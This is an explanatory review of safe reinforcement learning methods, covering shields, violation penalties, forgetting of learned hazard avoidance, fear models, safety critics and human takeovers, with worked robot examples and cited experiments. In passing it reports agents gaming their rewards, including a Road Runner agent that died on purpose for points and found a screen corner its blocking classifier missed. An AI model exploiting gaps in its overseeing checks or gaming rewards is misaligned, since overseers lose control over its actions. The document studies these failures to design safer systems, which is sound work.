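The penalty also made flight smoother. An agent that keeps pushing against its shield can oscillate, which engineers call *chattering*. In simulation, the drone's commands changed about half as fast with a penalty weight of 10 as with a weight of 1. On a real drone, the best shield-trained policy earned 316.1 points out of 375, while one trained with neither a shield nor a penalty earned 263.5. A policy trained with a violation penalty but no shield earned 311.7, so most of the gain doesn't require training with a shield.

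### When the shield's model is wrong

All these guarantees depend on the shield's model being correct. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) identifies a key limitation of existing shields: their model is "fixed and assumed correct".

*Fear Field* (Odriozola-Olalde, Arana-Arexolaleiba and colleagues, 2023) tested what happens when this assumption fails. The agent had to cross a frozen lake of 10 by 10 squares, 16 of which were holes. Its shield used a small neural network to predict the result of each move, and blocked moves that it predicted would end in a hole. Each move took the agent one square for the first 350 episodes, then two squares after the ice became slippery.

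Suppose the agent is two squares from a hole and moves towards it. The shield allows the move because it predicts that the agent will stop on the square in between, but the agent slides into the hole. The shielded agents had no violations in the first 350 episodes but fell into holes immediately after the change. They improved once the shield had collected new data and retrained its model.

Over 50 trials, the average probability of reaching a hole was 0.77% without a shield and 0.0156% with one. These averages include the early episodes, when unshielded agents were still learning where the holes were, so the fiftyfold difference overstates how well the shield protected agents on the slippery ice.

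The unshielded agents also fell into holes right after the change, even though they had learned from earlier falls to avoid them. Their policy relied on one-square moves, just as the shield did. The experiment is good evidence against trusting a fixed shield, but it doesn't show that learned avoidance would have kept the agent out of the holes.

A shield can also be wrong from the start if its model is based on too little data. Experiments in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) show that shields based on single best estimates of the environment's probabilities can violate their safety requirement. Suppose the warehouse robot has slipped once in 100 crossings of a ramp. The best estimate of the risk is 1%, so a shield that tolerates 2% allows the ramp, even though the true risk could easily be 4%.

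### Slow shields and missing backups

An accurate shield may still be too slow. For the simulated drone, a training step took 2.3 milliseconds without the shield and 11.6 to 14.6 with it. Shielding a team of robots takes further time because the shield needs every robot's proposed action before it can correct any of them. Zhang and colleagues avoid most of the computation by training a network to output the correction directly. Searching through 1,025 candidate actions instead took 18 times as long and gave no better results. However, their shield lacks a formal guarantee, and such guarantees were one of the main reasons to prefer a shield to a trained policy.

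An agent that depends on its shield also has no backup when the shield fails. If a shield misses one dangerous proposal in 10,000, a robot that proposes the shortcut on half its visits to the junction falls about once in 20,000 visits, while one that proposes it once in 1,000 visits falls about once in 10 million. Both rarely fall with the shield on, so ordinary testing might not reveal the difference.

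This calculation assumes that the robot and the shield make their mistakes independently. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that a shield can fail together with the system it protects if both use the same corrupted camera images, map or internal state.

### Shields that adapt

One reply to these objections is to improve the shield. When the shield's predictions are wrong, Fear Field, the method that gave the frozen-lake paper its title, widens the safety margin to match the latest error. If the agent slides one square farther than predicted, the shield then blocks every move predicted to end within one square of a hole. The margin returns to normal after the shield's model has been right for 800 steps.

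The method reduced the average probability of reaching a hole from 0.0156% to 0.00179%, and in 60% of trials the agent never reached one. But the margin appears only after the first wrong prediction, so it can't prevent a fall on the first slide. The agents also took longer to find a new route. In two of the 50 trials, the agent never settled on a policy after the ice returned to normal, because the shield had failed to update its model properly.

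A shield can instead keep extra distance from the start. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) describes an earlier method that adds "safe padding", which blocks any action that, according to the learned model, leads too close to an unsafe state. Padding protects against small errors, but the agent earns less reward.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues make the shield more cautious when there is less data. Their shield uses a range of probabilities that very likely contains the true one, and it must keep the agent safe even at the worst value in that range. After one slip in 100 crossings, a 95% upper limit on the ramp's risk is about 4.7%, so a shield with a 2% tolerance blocks the ramp. After 100 slips in 10,000 crossings, the limit is about 1.2%, so the shield allows it.

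This is a problem if the robot must collect the data itself, because it can't learn more about a ramp it isn't allowed to use. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* also considers an optimistic shield, which assumes the lowest risk in the range. If an action's risk range is 10% to 30% and the tolerance is 20%, the cautious shield blocks the action and the optimistic one allows it. The robot can then collect data on the action, but it may also have accidents that the cautious shield would have prevented.

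More data from a dry floor won't help if the floor later becomes wet. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) addresses such changes with a shield that infers the current dynamics while the agent operates and becomes more cautious when its predictions are uncertain. The shield consistently reduced violations under conditions outside the training range, with little extra computation. But it was tested only in simulation, and it needs existing data to learn how the dynamics can vary.

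### When a permanent shield is enough

A warehouse robot on a dry, well-mapped floor nearly meets the theorem's conditions. The hazards don't move, stopping is always safe, and the robot can wait for the shield to finish its calculation. In that setting, learned avoidance adds little protection. The designers should train the robot with the shield it will use in operation and check that this shield doesn't block too many safe routes.

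Learned avoidance matters more if the floor may become wet, the map may go out of date or the shield's computer may fail. Until someone corrects or restarts the shield, what happens depends on the actions the policy proposes. The policy provides protection only if it has learned something that the shield's model lacks, or if the fault leaves the policy's inputs intact. A crash of the shield's computer leaves those inputs intact, so the policy can still avoid hazards, but it can't if it relies on the same wrong map as the shield and has learned nothing that the shield's model lacks.

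An intervention penalty is a precaution that barely reduces performance in these cases. The drone trained with a weight of 10 flew almost as well with its shield as any other, and it could still follow its path without one. It is less clear how much such a policy would help if the environment changed. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues switched the shield off without changing the simulated drone's dynamics. Odriozola-Olalde and colleagues did change the dynamics, but their shielded agents always lost points for blocked actions (10 for a block by the ordinary shield, 2 for one by Fear Field), so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of a penalty.

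## What agents learn from hazards they actually enter

An agent without a shield enters the hazard and receives the penalty, which gives it information that a shielded agent doesn't get. In the spacecraft study, agents that lost points for speeding and never had a shield usually docked and rarely broke the speed limit. In other experiments, penalties reduced unsafe behavior but did not eliminate it. Agents that keep training can also forget a hazard they had learned to avoid.

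### How large the penalty should be

In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023) trained unshielded agents on five control tasks, such as following another car closely without hitting it. The penalty for each safety violation during training was 0, 10, 100 or 1,000 points. They trained ten agents per setting and tested each in 1,000 runs, counting violations and measuring task performance without the penalty. Agents trained with low penalties performed best on the tasks but broke the safety rules. Higher penalties made the agents safer but did not guarantee safety.

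In one task, the agent has to keep a ball bouncing for two minutes. It loses 1 point for each hit and 1,000 points if the ball dies. The learned policy needed about 48 hits per run, so the penalty for a dead ball was roughly 20 times the total penalty for hits, and the policy still wasn't safe. Under this scoring, skipping a hit raises the expected score whenever it adds less than a 0.1% chance of losing the ball.

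For the same reason, the warehouse robot took the short route when its chance of sliding was 0.1% at each spot beside the edge. The long route would be better only if the penalty for a fall exceeded about 600, or about 6,000 with a 0.01% chance of sliding.

A larger penalty doesn't help if the agent never receives it. Brorholt and colleagues trained some of their car-following agents for 12,000 runs. If a policy has a flaw that causes a crash in one run out of 12,000 on average, there is a 37% chance that the agent completes that many runs without crashing, and so never receives the penalty that could correct the flaw.

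Very large penalties can also stop an agent from doing its task. In *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022) gave agents 10 points for reaching a goal and took away 1,000 for stepping into lava. An attempt therefore gains points on average only if the risk of hitting lava is below about 1%, and an untrained agent's risk can easily be higher. Standard PPO agents found the best policy in some runs, but mostly they learned not to move.

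Policies trained with penalties perform poorly when a shield is added afterwards to repair them, as the game between four-legged robots already suggested. In Brorholt and colleagues' car-following task, agents trained with a penalty of 10 and then given a shield had an average cost of 11,371, compared with 6,912 for agents trained behind the shield.

### Two grid worlds

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* compares PPO agents with and without a shield in two grid worlds from the MiniGridSafe collection, with five training runs per condition. In the slippery world mentioned earlier, unshielded agents kept falling into lava throughout training. Agents in that world earned 1 point for reaching the goal, lost 1 for falling into lava, and had a 10% chance of sliding off course on slippery tiles.

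With these rewards, the agent gains little by being careful. Suppose a shortcut carries a 5% risk of lava and the safe route is ten steps longer. The shortcut is worth 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. With a discount factor of 0.99, the ten extra steps reduce the value of the safe route to about 0.904, which is only slightly higher. PPO also picks its actions partly at random during training, so some falls may have been exploration rather than the policy's preferred choice.

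In the other world, the agent had to reach a goal without being caught by a patrolling adversary. It earned 1 point for reaching the goal, lost 1 point if caught, and lost 0.01 points per step. The unshielded agents never learned an effective way to avoid the adversary, so their reward stayed low and the number of captures rose steadily. The shielded agents quickly learned to reach the goal.

The step penalty may have contributed to this failure. If a capture ends the episode, an agent that is caught after 10 steps loses 1.1 points, while one that evades the adversary for 200 steps without finding the goal loses 2. Until the agent has found the goal, it can therefore lose more points by evading the adversary than by being caught. The published experiments don't vary the rewards, so they can't show whether a different penalty would have worked.

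### How an agent forgets a hazard

An agent that has learned to avoid a hazard may later stop avoiding it. When a neural network trains on new data, it can lose what it learned from old data, which researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*. Avoiding a hazard can cause this forgetting, because the agent's new data then contains fewer encounters with the hazard.

Suppose the warehouse robot learns with deep Q-learning and stores its latest 100,000 steps in a *replay buffer*, from which the training program draws random batches.

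1. At first the robot falls about once every 500 steps. The buffer contains about 200 falls, and the network learns a very low value for driving towards the edge.
2. The robot stops going there. Every new step replaces the oldest one in the buffer, so 100,000 steps after the last fall, the buffer contains no falls.
3. Training continues on safe trips only. Each update changes weights that the network also uses for states near the edge, and no data remain to keep the values there low. If trips that pass a little closer to the edge are quicker, the network may extrapolate that driving closer still is even better.
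4. Eventually the network values the route over the edge more highly than the detour. The robot tries it and falls, the fall enters the buffer, and the process starts again.

A larger penalty doesn't break this cycle, because the penalty affects only updates that use a fall. A table of values would not have the problem, because it stores each entry separately.

*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) demonstrates the effect in a very simple game. A player on a hill can step left or right and earns more per turn the higher she stands, but the episode ends if she goes over the top. The solution is to step right when she is below a certain height and left when she is above it. A deep Q-learning agent quickly found a good policy and avoided falling, but with more training it collapsed to always moving right and fell.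 When the task was balancing a pole on a cart, the agent's failure rate leveled off above zero.

### From protection to penalties in Pong

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tested how long avoidance lasts after a human stops protecting the agent. They used the video game Pong and declared the area near the bottom of the screen a hazard for the agent's paddle. This rule isn't part of the game, and an agent without oversight broke it more than 10,000 times.

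For about four hours, a human watched the agent play and blocked every move into the forbidden area. After that, nobody blocked the agent, but it still received a penalty for each violation. The penalty was 46 points larger than the best score an agent achieved, so breaking the rule could never bring a net gain. The agent learned to avoid the area most of the time, but its violation rate seemed to settle at a low level above zero.

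To find the cause, Saunders and colleagues examined another agent. A classifier trained on the human's decisions kept blocking the agent's dangerous moves, and the agent received a penalty for each attempt. Once it had mastered the game, they measured how many violations it attempted per episode with learning on and off. They also compared sampling actions from the policy's probabilities with always taking the most likely action.

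| Choice of action | Learning on | Learning off |
|---|---|---|
| Drawn at random | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the most likely | 0.079 | 0 |

When the agent always took its most likely action, the rate of attempted catastrophic actions rose to about one in 13 episodes, so random choice was not the whole problem. The attempts became rarer only when learning was turned off, which is strong evidence of forgetting. While learning was on, the policy's probability of taking a catastrophic action kept varying between one in a billion and 0.3.

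Random choice may even have slowed the forgetting. An agent that samples its actions occasionally tries the forbidden move while its probability is still low, and the penalty pushes that probability back down. If the agent always took its most likely action instead, it would not be penalized until the forbidden move had become the most likely one.

Avoidance learned from blocked actions in shielded training can fade too, since the agent in the table received an intervention penalty throughout. A single unshielded test may be misleading if it is run when the policy is at one in a billion rather than at 0.3. Designers can prevent further forgetting by switching learning off before deployment, but they need to test the exact version they freeze, and a frozen policy can't adapt if the floor becomes slippery.

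Agents' falls into lava in MiniGridSafe could have the same cause. Repeating the table's comparison in that environment would help show whether the agents fall because they forget, because they are exploring, or because the penalty is too small.

### Keeping failures in the data

An obvious remedy is to stop the buffer from discarding failures. *Experience Replay for Continual Learning* (2018) reports tests of buffers that held a uniform random sample of everything the agent had experienced, on a sequence of tasks lasting 900 million game frames. Buffers of 450 million, 50 million and 5 million frames all worked well, and only the smallest led to slightly more forgetting.

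That experiment measured whether agents could still perform earlier tasks, each of which had supplied a large amount of data. Falls are much rarer. If an agent had 100 falls in 900 million steps, a uniform sample of 5 million steps would contain 0.6 falls on average. Even a buffer that keeps everything has this problem. Lipton and colleagues point out that failures make up an ever smaller share of the data as safe experience accumulates. With 100 falls among 10 million stored steps, a batch of 32 steps would contain a fall only about once in 3,000 updates.

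The program could instead draw failures more often than other steps. Lipton and colleagues tried this in their simple tasks and found no improvement over ordinary deep Q-learning. They suspect the agent also needs a warning in the states that lead up to a failure, which their method supplies with a separate fear model. The review *Replay in Deep Learning* (2021) describes a similar result for forgetting in general. Selecting experiences by the size of the reward or prediction error did not work well, while samples that matched the overall data or covered the range of states did about as well as an unlimited buffer. For rare hazards, covering the range of states seems more promising than matching the overall data, because it would keep some examples from places the agent no longer visits.

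More recently, *AdaMemento* (2024) proposed storing failed experiences in a separate buffer, so that they do not have to share space with successful trips. The program repeatedly trains an additional network on these failures until the network's predictions are accurate.

### A permanent list of mistakes

Shperberg and colleagues record failures in a list outside the network. Whenever the agent makes a catastrophic mistake, their program adds the state and action to the list and blocks the agent from taking that action in that state again. The list acts as a shield and needs no model of the environment.

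The test used a grid world where about 94% of episodes contained no lava and the rest had lava in varying places. The agents couldn't see the lava, only a code for the current arrangement, so they had to learn about each arrangement separately, except for the rarest, which shared a code. The agents with a list never repeated a mistake and were the only ones to converge to the best policy. Every other method, including three algorithms designed for safety, repeated at least one mistake within the first 200 episodes. When ten agents shared one list, they converged about ten times faster than when each kept its own.

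The list may also explain why these agents kept moving when standard PPO agents mostly didn't. These agents lost 1,000 points only once for each mistake, so the common arrangements soon stopped producing penalties.

Shperberg and colleagues state that the method depends on three assumptions: the states are discrete, the list fits in memory, and the agent is told which action was the mistake. The warehouse robot doesn't easily meet any of them. Its position is continuous, so an entry for 45.0 centimetres from the edge doesn't cover 45.1. If it falls because it braked too late, the last action before the fall isn't the one to forbid. And if a ramp causes a slip once in 1,000 crossings, a single slip could make the robot avoid the ramp permanently.

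As with any mask, the policy may choose the forbidden actions again if the list is lost.

Unlike a list, a classifier can generalise, but it makes mistakes. Saunders and colleagues trained one that prevented every violation in Pong, even by an agent previously rewarded for entering the forbidden area. In Road Runner, the agent could score more points by dying at the right moment and replaying the first level. After 16 million frames, the agent found a corner of the screen where the classifier didn't recognise the danger. Correcting errors in the training labels cut the death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame.

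Collecting failures for such a classifier takes longer as the agent improves. The Pong classifier needed 120 examples. A beginner agent produced one in every 166 observations, and a human needed 0.8 seconds per observation, so collecting them took about four hours. An agent that already avoided the hazardous area would produce one in about 100,000 observations, and collecting 120 would take 110 days.

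### Do current methods still forget?

Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, found that they do, at least when the task changes. A simulated robot arm had to close a faucet, push a button and close a drawer without tipping over a coffee mug. It trained on each task for 2 million steps and then repeated the sequence, with the same rule about the mug throughout.

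One of the algorithms was constrained policy optimization (CPO), which is designed to keep violations below a limit at every update. Its violations rose sharply when the arm switched from the faucet to the button. That rise could simply mean that the new movement was unfamiliar, but violations rose again when the arm returned to the button after 4 million steps on the other tasks, which is better evidence of forgetting. *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods* (2025), an earlier study by the same group, found that CPO agents forgot more than agents trained with a method designed to preserve old skills.

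That method is *elastic weight consolidation* (EWC), which makes it costly to change weights that mattered for earlier tasks:

loss = loss on the current task + Σ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ is a weight of the network, θᵢ* is its value at the end of an earlier task, and λ sets the strength of the protection. Fᵢ is large if a small change in the weight would greatly change the probabilities of the actions the agent took in that task. With λ at 2, moving a weight 0.5 away from θᵢ* adds 2.5 to the loss if Fᵢ is 10, but only 0.025 if Fᵢ is 0.1.

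Coursey and colleagues combined EWC with a safety penalty of five times the violation cost and called the result Safe EWC. They also tested it on a simulated running robot that lost and regained its legs while its speed limit stayed the same. The table gives averages over five training runs, and its two cost columns use different units.

| Method | Safety cost, runner | Safety cost, arm | Tasks completed, arm |
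|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 7,368 | 112,210 | 89% |
| PPO with EWC | 6,423 | 130,253 | 88% |
| CPO | 496 | 68,818 | 85% |
| PPO with adaptive penalty | 831 | 55,758 | 12% |
| Safe EWC | 393 | 25,014 | 14% |

Protecting old weights did little for safety unless the reward also penalised violations. With both measures, the arm's violations did not jump when the task changed, but it completed only 14% of its tasks. An arm that rarely reaches the button has fewer chances to knock over the mug, so the lack of a jump isn't good evidence of learned avoidance. CPO was the only safety method that completed most of the arm's tasks, but it also had the most severe forgetting.

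The runner results support Safe EWC more strongly. It earned slightly more reward there than CPO did, but its safety cost varied by about 450 between runs and tasks, so its lead over CPO may be due to chance. Coursey and colleagues also didn't test the same fixed penalty without EWC, so it is unclear how much the protected weights contributed to safety.

On the runner task, adding replay, which mixes old experience into PPO's updates, reduced the reward to about a quarter of what it was with PPO alone. The robot committed few violations, mainly because it ran slowly. On the other tasks, the program ran out of memory.

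## Turning near-misses into a training signal

Near-misses, such as slips that don't end in a fall, do less harm than accidents and may happen much more often, so an agent could learn about a hazard from them before it has a serious accident. But unless the training signal marks near-misses as bad, the agent learns from them as if they were successes.

### Why an unmarked near-miss looks like a success

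Suppose the warehouse robot's shortcut now earns 10 points at once but carries a 1% chance of a crash that loses 1,000. The shortcut is then worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −0.1 on average, while the detour is still worth 8.1, so the robot should take the detour. But there is about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of no crash in a hundred passes. In that case, every pass has earned 10 points, so the learner values the shortcut at 10 and prefers it.

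Suppose also that the robot's wheel slips over the edge on 10% of passes, and that one slip in ten ends in the crash. A hundred passes without a crash will still include about nine slips. Each of these earns the same 10 points as a smooth pass, so the learner's estimate is the same as if the wheel had never slipped.

A designer who knew these odds could penalize the slips themselves. A crash loses 1,010 points compared with a successful pass (the penalty plus the missed reward), so a slip with a one in ten chance of a crash should carry a penalty of 101 points. If this penalty replaces the loss from crashes, the shortcut is worth 10 − 0.1 × 101 = −0.1, which is the correct value. Because slips are ten times as common as crashes, the estimate is also steadier, with a typical error after 100 passes of about 3 points instead of 10. The slip penalty doesn't have to be accurate here, since anything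 above 19 points makes the detour the better choice.

It is hard to know how often a slip leads to a crash. If only one slip in a thousand did, the shortcut would be worth about 9.9, and a penalty of 101 would keep the robot off a good route. Estimating this rate from near-misses alone is slow. After 100 slips without a crash, the risk per slip could still be as high as about 3%, but the shortcut is the better route only if the risk is below 1.9%.

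Ordinary value learning can work out how much to penalise a slip if the robot's observations show it. Leaving discounting aside, once the robot has crashed often enough, the state with the wheel over the edge has a value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −91, which is 101 points below the value of a smooth pass. From then on, every slip lowers the shortcut's value even if the robot recovers, because Q-learning moves each action's value towards the value of the state that follows. Before the first crash, the state with the wheel over the edge has a value of 10, so a slip doesn't lower the shortcut's value.

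People can make a similar mistake. In experiments reported in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Dillon and Tinsley found that participants judged a manager whose project escaped failure by luck about as favourably as one whose project simply succeeded. Participants who knew about earlier near-misses also made riskier choices than those who didn't. A person can at least think about what nearly happened, while the robot has only its observations and the reward to learn from.

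### Charging for closeness

The most direct way to mark a near-miss is to measure how close the agent came to the hazard. The program divides the distance to the hazard by the speed of approach to get the *time to collision*, then subtracts points if the result is below a limit. If the limit is 3 seconds and the penalty is 1 point for each second below it, a robot half a metre from an edge and approaching at 0.25 metres per second has 2 seconds left and loses 1 point on that step. At 1 metre per second, it has half a second left and loses 2.5 points.

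A penalty based on time to collision misses some dangers. A robot driving parallel to the edge, 5 centimetres away, isn't approaching it, so its time to collision is infinite and it receives no penalty, even though one slide would take it over. A penalty based on distance alone would catch this case, but it would also penalise a robot that stands still beside the edge to unload. Both penalties require the designers to know what the hazard is and to have a sensor that can measure the distance to it.

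The penalty in CBF-RL, described earlier, depends on both distance and speed. Agents trained with this penalty but no shield did much better than agents penalized only for collisions, but the two penalties also differed greatly in size. Both groups could collide during training, so neither learned from near-misses alone.

### Fear models

If the designers can't measure how close an agent is to a hazard, a program can learn from past accidents which states are dangerous. Lipton and colleagues train a second neural network, the *fear model*, to predict whether a state will lead to a catastrophe within a set number of steps, called the *fear radius*. The designers only have to recognise a catastrophe after it has happened.

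With a radius of 5, the method works as follows:

1. When the agent has a catastrophe, the program stores the last five states before it in a danger buffer. Earlier states from the episode go into a safe buffer.
2. The fear model trains on batches drawn half from each buffer, with the label 1 for danger and 0 for safe. Its output F(s) is a number between 0 and 1.
3. The Q-learning target for the agent's action becomes r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′), where the *fear factor* λ sets the size of the penalty.

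The danger buffer keeps old catastrophes, so the penalty remains after the agent stops having accidents and would otherwise forget them. Lipton and colleagues also raise λ gradually from zero, because they found that this made training with wider fear settings more stable.

If the robot slips and then drives on for more than five steps, the slip goes into the safe buffer. This survived near-miss therefore counts as evidence against danger when the fear model is trained, while similar slips that ended in a fall count as evidence for it. The half-and-half batches distort the balance between the two. If danger states make up 1% of all experience, a state with a true risk of 10% gets a fear score of about 0.92. The score can rank states by danger, but it isn't a probability that designers can multiply by the severity of a crash.

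The method also depends on the radius. On the pole-balancing task, Lipton and colleagues first tried a short radius, and some agents survived for millions of steps while others had many catastrophes. In the runs with many catastrophes, the fear model signalled danger only in the last five moves, too late to save the pole. In the better runs, it often gave scores between 0.1 and 0.5 as the agent drifted towards danger, while there was still time to recover. They settled on a radius of 20.

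A wide radius can reduce the agent's reward if the best route runs close to a hazard. Lipton and colleagues prove that if rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step and the best policy spends at most a fraction ε of its time in danger states, a perfect fear model reduces the average reward by at most λε. With λ at 0.5 and ε at 2%, the loss is at most 0.01 per step. In the hill game, where λ was 40, the same ε would allow a loss of 0.8, so the guarantee is very weak.

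Agents with a fear model did far better than ordinary deep Q-learning agents on both simple tasks, and in the hill game they eventually stopped falling. On three Atari games, where losing a life counted as a catastrophe, they earned more reward. They also lost fewer lives in Asteroids, but in Seaquest they lost lives about as often as the ordinary agents. A fear penalty can therefore improve an agent's score without making it safer. These comparisons don't show what near-misses contribute, because both groups had real catastrophes and the danger labels came only from those.

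*Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent fear signal that doesn't require the agent to have an accident first. A network is given 38 short image sequences in which an agent takes up to three actions towards a hazard, and 38 in which it moves in other directions. During training, the network compares the agent's latest three images with these examples. If the resemblance to the dangerous ones exceeds a threshold, the agent loses points. The test is a simulated walk along a pavement, where stepping into the road ends the episode without any penalty.

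Each figure below is an average over five training runs of 1,000 episodes. An episode could last up to 150 steps.

| Training with PPO | Average episode length | Best task reward |
|---|---|---|
| No fear signal | 115 | 0 |
| Fear of sequences, low threshold | 129 | 0.057 |
| Fear of sequences, middle threshold | 135 | 0.026 |
| Fear of sequences, high threshold | 108 | 0.082 |
| Fear of single images | 61 | 0.028 |

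This comes close to comparing examples of near-misses with no examples. With the low and middle thresholds, agents lasted 14 to 20 steps longer, a modest gain given spreads of 8 to 11 steps. Longer episodes don't prove that the agents learned to avoid the road while still doing the task, because an agent that turns on the spot also survives. The average task reward was almost zero in every row, while an earlier method that used a known optimal policy achieved 0.77.

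The last row shows how a penalty for near-misses can backfire. The single-image signal penalised the agent almost constantly, by about 0.5 points per step. The agent would have lost roughly 73 points by surviving for 150 steps, but stepping into the road carried no penalty. According to Sanchez and colleagues, this made ending the episode optimal. A penalty for closeness therefore needs to be paired with a larger penalty for the violation itself, or the agent may learn to cause the accident.

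### Safety critics

A fear model treats every state within the radius as equally dangerous. A *safety critic* instead estimates the probability of a later violation, using the same kind of step-by-step update as Q-learning. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, define it by the equation

Q_risk(s, a) = c + (1 − c) γ_risk E[Q_risk(s′, a′)]

Here c is 1 if the state s is a violation and 0 otherwise, γ_risk discounts violations that are further in the future, and a′ is the next action under the current policy. With γ_risk at 1, the critic's estimate is 10% for the robot with its wheel over the edge and 1% for the shortcut as a whole.

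Such a critic can learn from a near-miss. When the robot enters the shortcut and slips, the critic updates its estimate for entering the shortcut towards 10%, even if the robot then recovers. The recovery then lowers the estimate for the slip, because it is evidence that the slip was survivable. But this works only if the data also contain violations. If c is 0 in every recorded state, a critic that predicts zero risk everywhere satisfies the equation.

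Thananjeyan and colleagues collect examples of violations before the main training. For their navigation tasks, they place the agent in different parts of the environment and steer it towards the nearest obstacle. In another task, a simulated arm has to lift a red block without toppling any of the blocks. They guide its gripper to the red block and add random noise to make toppling likely. They use these recordings to train the critic and a *recovery policy*, which looks for actions with the lowest estimated risk. During the main training, a separate task policy proposes actions, and the recovery policy takes over whenever a proposed action's estimated risk exceeds a threshold.

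In the block task, the system did much worse without training on the recordings first. The standard set had 20,000 steps, but 1,000 were enough for good performance. With fewer, performance fell significantly. When Thananjeyan and colleagues kept the recordings but stopped updating the critic and recovery policy afterwards, performance fell much less than it did without the recordings. Most of the benefit therefore came from a modest number of deliberate failures. The experiment varied the number of recorded steps but didn't separate recordings that ended in a violation from those that only came close, so it can't show whether the near-misses helped.

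Across six simulated tasks, the full method achieved 2 to 20 times as many successes per violation as the next best method, and on a real surgical robot it achieved about 3 times as many. Most of the comparison methods used the same critic and the same recordings. The advantage therefore comes mainly from handing control to a separate recovery policy, rather than from better warning of danger.

In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when a violation occurred, so the critic had detected the danger, but the recovery policy failed to avoid it. This is a reason to value near-misses in which the agent recovers by itself, since a record of a crash doesn't include an action that would have prevented it.

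Recovery RL also doesn't teach the task policy to avoid hazards without help. It credits the proposed action with the result of the recovery action, the same relabelling that left the warehouse robot indifferent between the detour and the deadly shortcut. Thananjeyan and colleagues found that the task policy rarely succeeded without this relabelling. The critic and the recovery policy hold what the system learns about danger, so both have to stay on. Oh and colleagues used a learned safety estimate in the same role in 2025, and it still allowed some violations.

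### Takeovers as failures

Many robots have a person watching them who takes control when something is about to go wrong. A program can record each takeover as a failure, which gives the learner a signal about the danger that a shield's intervention would usually hide. *LaND* (Kahn, Abbeel and Levine, 2020) did this with a small wheeled robot on pavements. A person followed the robot and took over when it had hit an obstacle or entered the road or a driveway, or was about to. The data covered 17.4 kilometres and contained 1,926 takeovers, about one every 9 metres.

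A neural network takes the current camera image and a sequence of planned steering commands, and predicts the probability of a takeover at each future step. The robot adds up these probabilities for many possible sequences, picks the sequence with the lowest total, executes its first command and plans again. Takeovers are rare among the recorded steps, so half of each training batch consists of sequences that end in one. The program also assumes that the robot remains in the failed state after a takeover, whatever it does, so an early takeover adds more to the total than a late one.

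Kahn and colleagues report that this robot navigated pavements it had never seen and did better than a standard imitation method and an earlier reinforcement learning method. The robot needed no separate reward for the task, since the task was to drive without takeovers. But the network receives the same label whether the robot hit a bicycle or the person stopped it just in time. The published comparison is between learning methods, so it can't show whether the near-misses taught the robot as much as the collisions did.

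A nervous operator can make a safe place look dangerous. Suppose the warehouse operator takes over at every slip and the program counts each one as a fall. If the penalty for a fall is only 20 points, the shortcut is actually worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 20 = 9.7, more than the detour. But it appears to be worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7, so the robot takes the detour unnecessarily. An operator who reacts too late causes the opposite error. The robot also learns nothing from how the operator brought it back to the pavement, since the network only predicts takeovers.

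In an earlier experiment, *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*, Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017) trained a quadrotor to fly around an obstacle. A pilot stepped in when a crash was imminent, and the program recorded each near-miss as a collision. The researchers also trained a model car, which was free to crash and detected real collisions with switches on its front.

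Their method is meant to make early collisions gentle. Several networks, each trained on a different random sample of the data, score the chance of a collision. The program adds a multiple of the scores' standard deviation to their average, then converts the result to a probability. An average score of −3 would normally mean a 5% risk, but with a standard deviation of 2 and a multiplier of 2, the score rises to 1, which means a 73% risk. The program uses this probability times the square of the speed as a penalty, so the robot moves slowly wherever its predictions are unreliable, and a collision there does little damage while still providing a true label.

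With this caution, the quadrotor had substantially fewer collisions in training, especially fast ones, but took longer to reach the desired speed. The car had 13% fewer crashes above 0.6 metres per second, based on only two experiments per condition, and completed almost 70% of its runs without a collision in both conditions. In simulation, a higher collision penalty did not make training safer. Both the quadrotor's near-misses and the car's crashes produced usable predictions, but the machines, tasks and amounts of data were too different to say which kind of label worked better.

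### Imagined hazards

An agent can also practise near-misses in a *world model*, a neural network that predicts what would happen after each action. It can repeat a simulated fall as often as needed without damaging anything. In *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?*, He, León and Belardinelli (2021) extended such a model with a network that labels each predicted state as safe or unsafe. The agent trains on simulated sequences of 15 steps. When it acts in the real environment, a shield simulates several futures for the proposed action and replaces the action if too many of them contain a safety violation. The agent gets a negative reward for every violation and every intervention.

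The experiments used a grid world with forbidden squares and a driving task in which a car should stop as close as possible to a cliff. The car's controls sometimes stuck, making it repeat its previous action. The comparison agent also trained in imagination, but without the shield. All figures are averages over five agents.

| Environment | Violations per test episode, no shield | Violations per test episode, imagined-futures shield | Training violations, no shield | Training violations, imagined-futures shield |
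|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, same layout | 2.25 | 0.30 | 2,306 | 1,262 |
| Grid, changing layout | 33.7 | 4.5 | 15,309 | 14,018 |
| Cliff, controls stick 10% of the time | 0 | 0 | 90 | 58 |
| Cliff, controls stick 50% of the time | 0.54 | 0.18 | 158 | 92 |

The shield stayed on in these tests, so the lower violation rates reflect the combined performance of the agent and shield. The agent still needed many real violations during training. He and colleagues call this a necessary sacrifice, because the safety label initially contains no information about which states are unsafe. In the grid with changing layouts, the shield prevented fewer than one in ten training violations.

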